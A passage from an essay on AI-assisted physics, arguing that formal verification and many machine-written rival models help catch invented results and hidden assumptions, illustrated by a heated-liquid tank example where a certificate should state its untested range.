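*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) argues that formal methods can force AI systems to be precise about every step, which makes invented results less likely and helps uncover loopholes and contradictions. Earlier projects partly support this. Lean exposed missing conditions in a textbook derivation, and INDRA's simulations exposed missing processes in a diagram of p53.

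AI also makes rival models much faster to write. The woman could ask for ten models, each with a different way her liquid might heat itself, and have a verifier check whether it overheats at full power in any of them. A human modeller would rarely have time for this. The list might still omit the right mechanism, but if the liquid overheated in even one model, the proof would fail and she would have a reason to test the liquid.

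This is a strong argument for explicit models, and the tank example supports it. The fitted equation has three terms, and the proof relies on a claim anyone can read, that the equation holds up to 64 °C. Both are easier to question than a neural network, but someone still has to question them, and a certificate marked "verified" makes that less likely. An engineer would do better to include the claim in the certificate: "safe at full power if the equation holds up to 64 °C; no measurements above 37 °C".
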